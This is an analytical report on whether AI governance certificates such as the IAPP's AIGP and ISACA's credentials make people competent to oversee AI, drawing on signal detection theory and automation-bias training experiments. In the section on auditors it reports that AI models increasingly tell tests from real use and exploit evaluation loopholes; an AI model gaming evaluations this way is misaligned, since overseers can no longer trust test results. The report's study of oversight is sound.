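# Can short professional credentials produce people competent to oversee AI systems?

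## What overseeing an AI system takes, and how competence can be measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist reviewing the bleeds that an AI tool has marked on a head scan and someone in a control room watching driverless cars. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, defines oversight as a deliberate activity that mitigates the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By this definition, oversight is effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

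Governments have begun to demand people who can oversee AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems (in hiring, credit scoring or medicine, for example) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reports that US federal agencies must provide AI training as part of the oversight of their high-impact systems. To meet the demand, providers sell courses and exams that take hours or weeks of preparation and end in a certificate. They promise, in effect, that these short credentials will turn an employee into an overseer. Whether the credentials build the ability to notice and stop an AI system's errors, or mainly make an organisation look responsible, depends partly on what the overseer does, because people use "overseer" for quite different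 jobs.

### Three kinds of overseer

The operator works closest to the system, checking its outputs one at a time or watching it run. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, divide operators by what happens if they do nothing. Some must approve each output before it takes effect, like a clerk who signs off on loan decisions. Others watch a system that carries on unless they interrupt it. Inattention leads the first kind to approve everything and the second to let the system run unchecked.

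The governance or compliance officer decides which systems the organisation may use, who reviews their outputs, what records staff keep, and when a system has to go back to its maker. This officer may never look at an individual output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model.

The auditor or evaluator tests systems from outside, before release or during use. This has become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an evaluator can run a test correctly and still misjudge the system.

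The abilities involved overlap only a little. Organisations typically give the operator's role either to experts in the field or to people with special training in detecting AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Someone who cannot read a head scan will not notice a missed bleed, whatever they know about neural networks. A governance officer, on the other hand, can write a sensible policy on overriding the system without being able to tell when anyone should override it. So an exam on law and risk management might be decent evidence about a governance officer and no evidence at all about an operator. (One person can of course hold several of these roles, which makes the confusion easier.)

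### How operators go wrong

Psychologists who studied cockpits and control rooms named the main failures in overseeing automation long before the current wave of AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, repeats the usual definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

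In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions using software with safety alerts, some of which the experimenters had made wrong or left out. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a real danger, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without the software, and they also acted on false alerts. One would want a competent overseer for a tool like this, which helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong.

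Automation complacency is a related problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three conditions for it: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performance fails as a result. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when they are multitasking near the end of a shift. This makes the problem hard to cure with a course, since a course changes neither the system's reliability nor the length of the shift.

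Overseers must also be able to intervene when they notice an error. Gaube and colleagues list the requirements for intervening, which include permission to act, willingness to act, and an intervention that is possible in the time available. If a competent nurse spots a bad recommendation but has no right to override it, the problem is the design of the job.

### Knowledge, skill and performance

We distinguish between knowing that an AI system makes certain mistakes (knowledge), spotting such a mistake when asked (skill), and spotting one unprompted during real work (performance).

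A multiple-choice exam tests knowledge. A candidate can learn in an afternoon that chatbots invent citations, and then answer every question on the subject correctly. But Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that someone who knows that models invent things may still fail to catch an invention in their own work under time pressure. Most scales of "AI literacy" don't even test knowledge, because they ask people to rate themselves. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 such scales in which only 3 measured what people could do.

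A more ambitious exam can test skill by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the candidate catches. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test that includes tasks of this kind. When they instructed a model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. They also found that a current commercial model, given the source document, corrected every error in a draft in 10 out of 10 runs. A candidate who takes such an exam at home with an AI assistant open may therefore be demonstrating the assistant's skill.

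An exam cannot measure how someone performs on the job, because candidates know they are being tested. They expect errors, look for nothing else, and lose nothing by raising an objection. An operator at work may go weeks without encountering a serious error. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of whatever the system produces. A skilled person can fail under those conditions in ways an exam would not have predicted.

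Measuring overseers' performance is possible but demanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways an auditor might check that oversight works. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer "has received adequate training" and that a stop button exists. With an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. To get close to everyday performance, researchers would have to plant errors in ordinary work without telling overseers when. The empirical test needs people who can design experiments, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat it as systems and staff change. The checklist takes few resources, and a training certificate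 is the sort of document that satisfies it.

### Catching more errors without judging any better

If an organisation tests its overseers on planted errors and they catch more after a course, they may have become better at telling errors from correct output, or only more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates the two possibilities.

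*Beyond detection rate* gives the standard vocabulary. Adapted to oversight, a hit is the rejection of a wrong output and a miss is its acceptance; a false alarm is the rejection of a correct output. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Discrimination, the ability to tell wrong from right, is then

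d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is about −1.64, z(95%) is about +1.64. An overseer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d' of zero. Response bias, the general readiness to reject, has its own measure, the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A lower c means a more suspicious overseer.

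Take an invented example. An overseer reviews 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, once before a course and once after it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 12 (60%) |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 180) | 9 (5%) | 27 (15%) |
| Discrimination, d' | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.82 | 0.39 |

The course provider can truthfully advertise a 20% rise in the number of errors caught. But the overseer has become more suspicious and, on these figures, somewhat worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. If discrimination had stayed at 1.64 and the overseer had only become more willing to reject outputs, catching 12 errors would have meant wrongly rejecting about 15 good outputs instead of 27.

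Plain accuracy would also be an unreliable measure. Before the course, the overseer judged 181 of the 200 outputs correctly, only one more than someone who accepted every output without reading it.

Extra suspicion can still be worth having. Here the overseer caught 2 more errors and threw away 18 more good outputs, which is a fair bargain if a missed error costs more than nine needless rejections. In a hospital pharmacy it might. But a manager could get the same result with a one-line instruction to reject more, and nobody needs a credential for that. (Nor should anyone read much into a single overseer's result. With 20 wrong outputs, a hit rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a move from 10 catches to 12 could easily be luck.)

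In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had 32 US intelligence analysts judge whether 40 images were real or AI-generated, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the flaws typical of generated images, and had them judge 40 more. The analysts' ability to tell real images from generated ones (d') rose by 0.36, while their tendency to call images fake (the criterion) increased only slightly, which could be chance. The reported accuracy gain of 9 percentage points looks too high, because it relies on a regression term that, in this design, mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the two sets of images. Comparing trained with untrained analysts on the same set, using the paper's published coefficients, gives a gain of 5 or 6 points. That is still respectable for half an hour of training, but it is a gain in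 skill, measured straight after the lesson on a task that consisted only of looking for fakes.

Other lessons have done less well on this measure. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier training that raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5, so some of the improvement came from participants becoming more inclined to call any face fake. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study, Indian participants played a short game meant to teach them to recognise fake news, but became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their response bias shifted in only one ordering of the headlines, and the evidence for that shift was indecisive.

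*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* compares people with different amounts of clinical experience judging medical images. Sensitivity (d') was 1.45 for novices, 2.22 for medical participants with fewer than four clinical rotations, and 2.73 for those with four or more. There was no reliable change in criterion, so the more experienced groups had much sharper judgement without being more suspicious in general. Hurrying lowered d' in every group, which suggests that working conditions can reduce the benefit of experience.

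Researchers on AI advice use much the same idea under the name "appropriate reliance", which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take to mean the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. They argue that questionnaires about trust do not measure appropriate reliance. They reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures to test ways of improving reliance; 7 reported a positive effect, 5 a negative one and 6 no clear effect. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the benefits of training and other remedies inconsistent. A course provider therefore cannot assume that its training improves reliance, and a fair test has to count good outputs rejected as well as errors caught.

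### Teaching, selecting, legitimising

If holders of a certificate catch more errors than their colleagues, with no more false alarms, the course may have taught them to. Or the credential may have selected people who would have done just as well without the course, because careful people signed up and careless people failed the exam. A credential that only selects can still help an employer choose whom to appoint, but the difference matters to an employer who plans to send existing staff on the course. The medical image figures have the same ambiguity, because nobody randomly assigned the participants to their clinical rotations.

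Researchers could test whether a course teaches by randomly assigning some people to take it and checking whether they then distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs better than the rest. Ideally, the test would take place weeks later, during ordinary work, and use kinds of errors the course did not cover, because employers pay for skills that transfer in these ways. To test whether a credential selects competent people, researchers would compare exam scores with later performance and check whether those who passed were already better before they enrolled.

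The remaining possibility is that a credential legitimises: a regulator, customer or court sees certified staff and concludes that the organisation has its AI system under control. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and that overseers may then be blamed for failures instead of the designers or the organisation. Evidence for this effect would be outsiders treating a certified organisation more favourably even though its overseers catch no more errors than those elsewhere and have no more time or authority than before. A credential can both legitimise and teach, so showing one effect does not rule out another.

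The IAPP, a professional association that sells a credential in AI governance, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume that it is enough. A certificate is similarly weak evidence unless someone has measured how often its holders catch the system's errors and how often they wrongly reject its correct outputs.

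## The AI governance certificates now on sale

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a non-profit founded in 2000, sells the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. The IAPP's earlier certifications dealt with data protection. It added AI governance training in 2023 and an exam in April 2024, priced at 649 dollars for members and 799 dollars for non-members (IAPP, 2024).

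### What the AIGP requires

IAPP's *The AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) sets no prerequisites for the exam, so anyone who pays the fee may take it. The handbook lists lawyers, compliance staff, data scientists and social scientists among suitable candidates. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. The IAPP also offers a course, which took two full days at its 2026 summit.

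The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of which are scored, and lasts two and three-quarter hours, according to IAPP's web page for the credential, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. Under the 2024 handbook, about 30% of the questions belonged to case studies, and every question had a single right answer. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* now also describe a harder type, in which a candidate might have to pick the three right options out of five and gets no credit for finding only two. Candidates can sit the exam at a test centre or at home, where a remote proctor watches through the webcam and all other programs must stay closed. This at least makes it harder to get the answers from an AI model.

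The pass mark for the AIGP is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. After trial runs and statistical analysis, a board of experts decides how many right answers a candidate needs, and the IAPP labels that number 300, so a score of 300 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. The IAPP (2025) handbook for all its certifications gives a made-up example of 50 out of 75, but the IAPP does not give the real number for the AIGP. Candidates receive their scaled score and a percentage for each section, but no count of right answers, and they can't review the questions they got wrong.

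A certification lasts two years. Holders can renew it without retaking the exam, but they need 20 hours of continuing education and either IAPP membership (295 dollars a year) or a maintenance fee of 250 dollars for the two years. The credit table in the 2024 handbook allows up to 12 hours for podcasts and web conferences, and up to 12 hours for attending a single event. Holders can also earn up to seven credits for practical work such as auditing an AI system or red-teaming one (attacking it to find its flaws). But 12 hours of podcasts and a day at a conference would be enough, so a holder can stay certified for years without examining an AI system.

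It is unclear how many people hold the AIGP. More than 41,000 people hold some IAPP certification, but the association's FAQs do not break that figure down by credential. Over 4,000 people had signed up for the AIGP training when the association announced the exam, but that figure does not show how many later passed.

### Which overseer the AIGP describes

The IAPP writes its exams from a "body of knowledge", a published outline of topics, and promises that no question will fall outside it. The AIGP outline had seven domains in 2024 and now has four: the foundations of AI governance; the laws, standards and frameworks that apply to AI; governing AI development; and governing AI deployment and use. The IAPP revises its outlines every year, and the February 2026 revision added AI laws other than the EU's.

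Four tasks from the current outline give a fair idea of the job it describes:

- Establish policies and procedures for the whole life cycle of an AI system.
- Evaluate the factors and risks that bear on a decision to deploy the system.
- Perform the key activities for assessing the system.
- Govern the system's release, monitoring and maintenance.

Writing policy and making the deployment decision are the governance officer's job. Assessing the system sounds more like an auditor's job, though in this outline the assessment supports the organisation's own decision. Monitoring is closest to the operator's job, but the task here is to govern the monitoring, which in practice means deciding what somebody else should watch.

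In one of the study guide's sample questions, the candidate has to choose, from a list of five, three metrics that an organisation should track once a model is in use. The list includes data drift (live data moving away from the data the model learned from), data quality, and historical training data. Someone who answers correctly has learned something that would help them design a dashboard, but the question provides no evidence that they would notice drift on that dashboard among many other numbers. The other two sample questions concern the meaning of "explainable" and the purpose of an AI impact assessment. In the terms of the previous section, all three test knowledge.

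The case studies could in principle come closer to testing skill. A question might describe a hiring tool that has begun to reject more older applicants and offer four explanations. But the candidate then already knows from the question that something has gone wrong, and only has to say what, or what to do next. To test detection, the exam would need to include systems that work properly alongside systems that fail, let the candidate judge either kind sound, and count false alarms as well as correct detections. The published format does none of this.

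The IAPP makes several different claims about what the credential proves. According to the study guide, it shows a "fundamental understanding of AI governance". The credential's web page says a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI, and another IAPP page, *AIGP*, says the credential "demonstrates competency in AI development". A multiple-choice exam that requires no experience is reasonable evidence for the first claim, very thin evidence for the second, and hardly any evidence for the third, since nobody taking the exam has to develop anything.

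### ISACA, ISO/IEC 42001 and OpenAI

ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, has built its AI credentials on older ones. Candidates for its Advanced in AI Audit certification (AAIA) must hold ISACA's certification for information systems auditors or another audit or accountancy title, such as US certified public accountant. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours (ISACA candidate guide, 2025). Holders must complete ten hours of education on AI each year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

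The largest part of the AAIA exam, 46%, covers AI operations. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists testing techniques and the supervision of AI outputs and decisions among the topics in this part. These topics deal more directly with a system's behaviour than most of the AIGP outline does. Of the 23 tasks on the same page, 21 begin with "evaluate", but the auditor mostly evaluates the organisation, including its policies, vendor management and programme for handling incidents.

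Those tasks include evaluating the design and effectiveness of controls on AI. Human oversight is such a control, so an AAIA holder may well judge whether a company's overseers do their job. The auditor can use a checklist or an empirical test, the choice Langer and colleagues described. An auditor who uses the checklist will ask to see the overseers' training certificates, and the organisation will then be relying on the auditor's short credential as evidence for the overseers' short credentials.

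ISACA has two other AI credentials. Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for security managers who already hold CISM or CISSP, two established security certifications, according to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ISACA Launches AI-Centric Security Management Certification* lists AAISM's three domains as governance, risk management, and technologies and controls. Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) is for risk staff, who need experience in an IT risk or advisory role and one of 25 certifications, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*.

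The AAIR launch in April 2026 came with an ISACA poll in which 59% of respondents were unsure whether their organisation could shut down an AI system in an incident (Milburn, 2026, *ISACA launches AAIR certification for AI risk and governance*). That figure is worrying and a good reason to investigate, but it is a weaker argument for an exam, because a company that can't switch a system off mostly lacks a shutdown mechanism or a person with the authority to use it.

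ISACA plans to complete the set with a governance certification. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported in October that ISACA was accepting applications for a beta version and planned to launch the certification in early 2027. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it to journalists as an "umbrella" over the work of security, audit and risk staff.

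An AAIA holder has already passed at least one other professional exam and usually has a background in audit. If AAIA holders turned out to be better at auditing AI than other people, much of the difference might come from their years of auditing, and an employer would learn little about what the AI exam had added. The AIGP is open to anyone, so an employer cannot infer a holder's work experience from the certificate alone.

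Several firms also certify "lead auditors" for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation runs its AI. Companies can have an outside body certify that they meet the standard, and the lead auditor runs the audit. TRECCERT offers its certification online and on demand for an introductory price of 519 euros, and 699 euros afterwards. Certiprof (2026) launched another in June for compliance managers, IT auditors and consultants. These auditors examine how an organisation manages AI, so a hospital with a well-kept risk register could pass while its triage model kept missing strokes in younger patients, unless its procedures included checking for that.

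In September 2025, OpenAI also announced certifications for different levels of AI fluency, from basic workplace use to prompt engineering, with a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. These cover using AI well, which overlaps with oversight only where users have to check the model's output.

| Credential | Issuer | Needed before entry | Preparation and test | Intended role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
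| AIGP | IAPP | Nothing | At least 30 hours of study advised; 100 multiple-choice questions in 2.75 hours | Compliance, legal, risk and technical staff who govern AI |
| AAIA | ISACA | An audit or accountancy title | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | Auditors |
| AAISM | ISACA | CISM or CISSP | Exam | Security managers |
| AAIR | ISACA | Risk experience and one of 25 certifications | Exam | IT risk staff |
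| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | TRECCERT | Online enrolment | Certification online, on demand | Auditors of AI management systems |

The credentials in the table are meant for people who write the rules for oversight and people who audit them, not for the radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan or the clerk who signs off on loan decisions. That focus is sensible, and it becomes a problem only if an organisation treats an AIGP holder in the legal department as proof that its operators can catch errors.

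### What the issuers can show

A certification body can ask a national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, to audit how it works. These audits usually use ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. Among other things, the standard requires the people who teach to be kept separate from those who examine, which is why the IAPP's trainers can't see the exam questions.

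The AIGP does not have this accreditation. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four of the association's privacy credentials but not the AIGP. The 2025 handbook confirms this, but adds that the AIGP follows the same policies and procedures as the accredited credentials. That may well be true, but accreditation exists so that buyers do not have to take the issuer's word for it. Some sellers have made this unclear. *Complete guide to the AI Governance Professional certification*, from the training company QA, describes the AIGP as "created and accredited by the IAPP", but the IAPP's approval of its own exam is not independent accreditation.

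Other issuers have also been accredited. TRECCERT says it received the first accreditation for certifying people in ISO/IEC 42001, from ANAB. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had accredited its lead auditor and lead implementer schemes in August. CompTIA has ANAB accreditation for SecAI+, a credential in AI security. Buyers who want a properly run exam therefore have some choice.

Accreditation also determines who may be called "certified". PECB's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Professional Candidate Handbook* reserves the term for people who pass a scheme that meets ISO/IEC 17024. Those who finish a certificate programme are "certificate holders" and are neither certified nor licensed. Few managers reading a CV will know the difference. A properly run exam can still measure the wrong thing. An accreditor checks that the exam is impartial and matches the issuer's list of competences, but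 nobody checks what problems the holders catch at work.

The more direct kinds of evidence are scarce. A job analysis is a study of what people in a role do, used to choose exam topics. The IAPP reports that its exam boards turn large surveys of qualified professionals into bodies of knowledge. For the AIGP, the 2024 handbook describes a collaboration with an advisory board of leading figures in responsible AI. This is a reasonable way to begin in a new field, but there were few established AI governance jobs to analyse in 2024, so the topics reflect what experts thought people in those jobs ought to know.

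The IAPP's handbooks, study guide and FAQs don't give a pass rate for the AIGP, which would at least show how selective the exam is. There also appears to be no public study linking exam scores for any of the credentials above to how well holders later govern, audit or oversee an AI system. Outsiders would struggle to do such a study alone. AIGP candidates sign a confidentiality agreement promising not to discuss the questions without the IAPP's written approval and not to contribute to a competing certification for three years. Exam security is a reasonable justification for the first promise, but only the IAPP is in a position to compare scores with performance, and it also earns fees from the certification.

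### The case for a profession

The IAPP gave its reasons in an essay written while the EU AI Act was still in draft. It argued that there are too few people to carry out AI rules, and predicted demand for hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals "in short order". It cited its own history in privacy, a field that was already growing when Europe's General Data Protection Regulation began requiring many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Demand then rose so fast that companies were still catching up long after the law took effect. The IAPP argued that building the AI governance profession before the law arrives would avoid a similar shortage.

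The essay then lists what a profession needs, including specialist knowledge that members share and keep up to date, recognised credentials, a code of conduct and recognition from regulators. The IAPP argues that a profession, once it exists, can spread good practice across borders and respond to new risks faster than regulators can. When the exam launched, Ashley Casovan, who runs the association's AI Governance Center, made the narrower claim that certifications "establish a common level of competencies".

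People from law, engineering and risk management use the same words for different things, and spending 30 hours on the same outline probably helps them work together. A multiple-choice exam is a good way to check whether they have learned it. The code of conduct asks holders to take on only work they can do competently, which is a useful promise for an operator to make as well. But the code has limited force, because someone who loses their IAPP certification can keep working in AI governance, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop seeing patients.

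The privacy comparison supports the forecast of demand better than it supports the value of the credential. It shows that when a law requires organisations to appoint someone, they look for qualified people and buy training. To justify the exam, the essay would need to show that organisations with certified privacy staff protected personal data better than those without, and it gives no figures on this.

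The association has since tried to define these professionals more precisely. Casovan presented its new framework in *AI Governance Skills Framework* on 30 September 2026. The framework draws on four years of IAPP surveys and on public job adverts from January to July 2026 that explicitly called for AI governance work. The team sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It then wrote role descriptions using a template from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The team found that AI governance is spread over many jobs that overlap a good deal.

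The order of events is awkward for the AIGP. The exam went on sale in April 2024, and the IAPP's systematic description of the jobs arrived two and a half years later. Linking the roles to particular education is something Casovan leaves for future versions, once the market has matured. If the work really divides into eight types, it also seems unlikely that one exam could show competence in all of them, and the natural next step would be to ask which of the eight the AIGP prepares people for. (Job adverts show what employers ask for, of course, and employers in a new field may not know what they need.)

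The most detailed public complaint about the exam comes from Donna Gallaher, a cybersecurity executive with more than 20 years' experience who failed it twice after passing two of the IAPP's privacy exams. *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam* argues that the exam rewards "utopian" answers over those a business would choose. In an example from Gallaher's preparation, an AI system shows bias against a demographic group during testing but stays within the limits the project had set. The expected answer was to form a committee of stakeholders to reassess the model. Gallaher would have had the organisation launch it and investigate the bias at the same time.

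The FAIR Institute, which published the complaint, promotes a rival approach. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) expresses risk in probabilities and sums of money. Gallaher co-chairs the institute's Atlanta chapter and recommends FAIR as the remedy. A candidate who has failed twice also has an obvious reason to blame the exam. The IAPP's answer to the example seems at least defensible. The limits may have been set before anybody knew about the bias, and the people whom the system disadvantages might reasonably want the limits reviewed before the launch.

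Gallaher's objection that candidates get no explanation of their wrong answers holds up better, since the IAPP's own FAQs confirm that candidates may not review those answers. A candidate who misunderstands something important about AI risk can therefore fail, pay 475 or 625 dollars for another attempt, and pass with the same misunderstanding. An exam that fails an experienced risk executive might be demanding, or it might be testing agreement with a particular school of governance. The missing data on how people who pass and people who fail later perform could settle which. Both sides of this argument also start after the bias has been discovered, and disagree only about the meeting that should follow.

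### Whether governments will license evaluators

None of these certifications is a licence. Anyone may call themselves an AI auditor, and the EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require a certificate. The IAPP's essay lists regulatory recognition among the things a profession needs and cites US Executive Order 13960, which has federal agencies name responsible officials and provide training. The order creates demand for courses but doesn't specify their content.

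The British government has gone further towards a formal scheme, at least on paper. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first, with certification or registration of AI assurance professionals as a later step. In the United States, a 2024 Senate bill, the VET AI Act, would have set up a committee to recommend criteria for certifying people or organisations that test AI systems, but Congress did not pass it that session. Both plans leave the hardest part to a committee, which would have to decide which abilities distinguish competent evaluators from incompetent ones and how to test for them.

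## Pilots and plant operators: early experiments on training against automation bias

More than twenty years before anyone sold a certificate in AI governance, psychologists were testing whether training helps people catch a machine's mistakes. Their participants, mostly students, operated a simulated aircraft or life-support plant with the help of an automated aid. The researchers planted errors, counted how many went uncaught, and compared people who had received different kinds of training.

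### Explaining the bias to student pilots

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer screen. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, while the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice on another six.

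Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students watching the same gauges without it overlooked 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance (about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84), which is a reason to keep using it. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

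These students relied on the aid even though they estimated its reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment tested remedies, with 144 students flying either alone or in two-person crews. The co-pilots helped to watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka also varied the training:

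- With normal training, students learned that they could check the aid's advice against the instruments.
- With verification training, they learned that they must check it.
- With training on automation bias, they also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

Half the students in each condition also saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

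Students with normal training followed, on average, 3.84 of six pieces of wrong advice. Those ordered to check the advice followed 3.31, and those taught about the bias followed 2.59. Only the last group differed reliably from the others. None of the training changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member affected either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), which reported the crew study in an aviation psychology journal, reached the same conclusions.

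The briefing on the bias cut commission errors by a third, a respectable effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But the students who received it still fell short of competence, following 43% of the wrong advice even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Each kind of training was given to 32 crews or solo pilots, who were tested right after the briefing, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would have lasted a week. Skitka also did not report how often each group ignored good advice, but extra suspicion probably did little harm in this task because students could check the advice by glancing at a gauge.

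Another of Skitka's experiments may explain why the briefing helped with only one kind of error. Seventy students imagined piloting a damaged aircraft whose computer identified one engine as the problem while the gauges indicated the other. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, and they generally went with the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they do not look at the other instruments, not because they look and then dismiss what they see.

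If so, a briefing can work by prompting people to look. On-screen advice shows people when and what to check. When the system misses an event, they have no such cue and must constantly scan every gauge while steering to catch it. Knowing about automation bias does not free up attention for that. Skitka did not test this explanation, but it fits the results.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

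A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology later asked whether trainees do better if they experience the aid's failures instead of only hearing that failures are possible. Their simulator, AutoCAMS, imitates a spacecraft's life-support system, in which five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and a diagnostic aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. The operator has to confirm the diagnosis or find a better one and order the right repair, while also recording a carbon dioxide reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

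The simulator hides most readings until the operator clicks on them, then shows each for ten seconds, so the researchers had a log of what every operator checked. They measured monitoring by counting clicks in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid indicated that all was well. They measured how thoroughly operators checked a diagnosis by the share of the necessary readings they opened before ordering a repair, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

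*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded for not following instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use a diagnostic aid and were all told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two faults out of ten, and the experimenter went over their fault records with them after each practice unit.

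The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only received the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%.

So the warned students learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from the training. The training helped by letting students experience their first failure where it could do no harm. This matters a lot in a hospital or a power plant, where staff would otherwise learn from a real accident.

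But when the aid misdiagnosed a fault, 17 of the 23 students ordered the wrong repair it proposed, and they came almost equally from the two groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms monitored the plant more while the aid reported no problem (about 19 clicks a minute, against 14 in the other group). They did not check its diagnoses any more carefully, as both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed.

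The Berlin group had already run the companion experiment, also with 24 participants, in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues, these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but did not monitor the plant any more closely when no alarm was showing. In each experiment, people learned to guard only against the failure they had practised. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover every function of an automated system and the failures associated with each.

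The sample was small, but the difference between 80% (8 of 10 students) and 18% (2 of 11) is large enough to be convincing. The lack of transfer is less certain, because each student met only one misdiagnosis in the test and a moderate effect on commission errors could easily have gone unnoticed among 23 people. The mirror-image result in the companion experiment makes chance a less likely explanation, although that part of its analysis was exploratory.

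If the pattern does hold, it is a problem for general courses on overseeing AI. The spacecraft's aid had two functions, so a trainer could stage a failure of each in an afternoon. A chatbot that drafts reports can invent a source, get a sum wrong, leave out an important fact, or fail in a new way after an update. A course can stage only some of these failures, and an overseer who has practised spotting invented sources may be no better at noticing missing facts.

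### What one failure does to trust and checking

Two years later, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on the same simulator. To take part, students had to pass a 45-minute practical test in managing faults without the aid. The aid then gave each student either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or twenty over two hours, before giving the wrong diagnosis on which the researchers tested them. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

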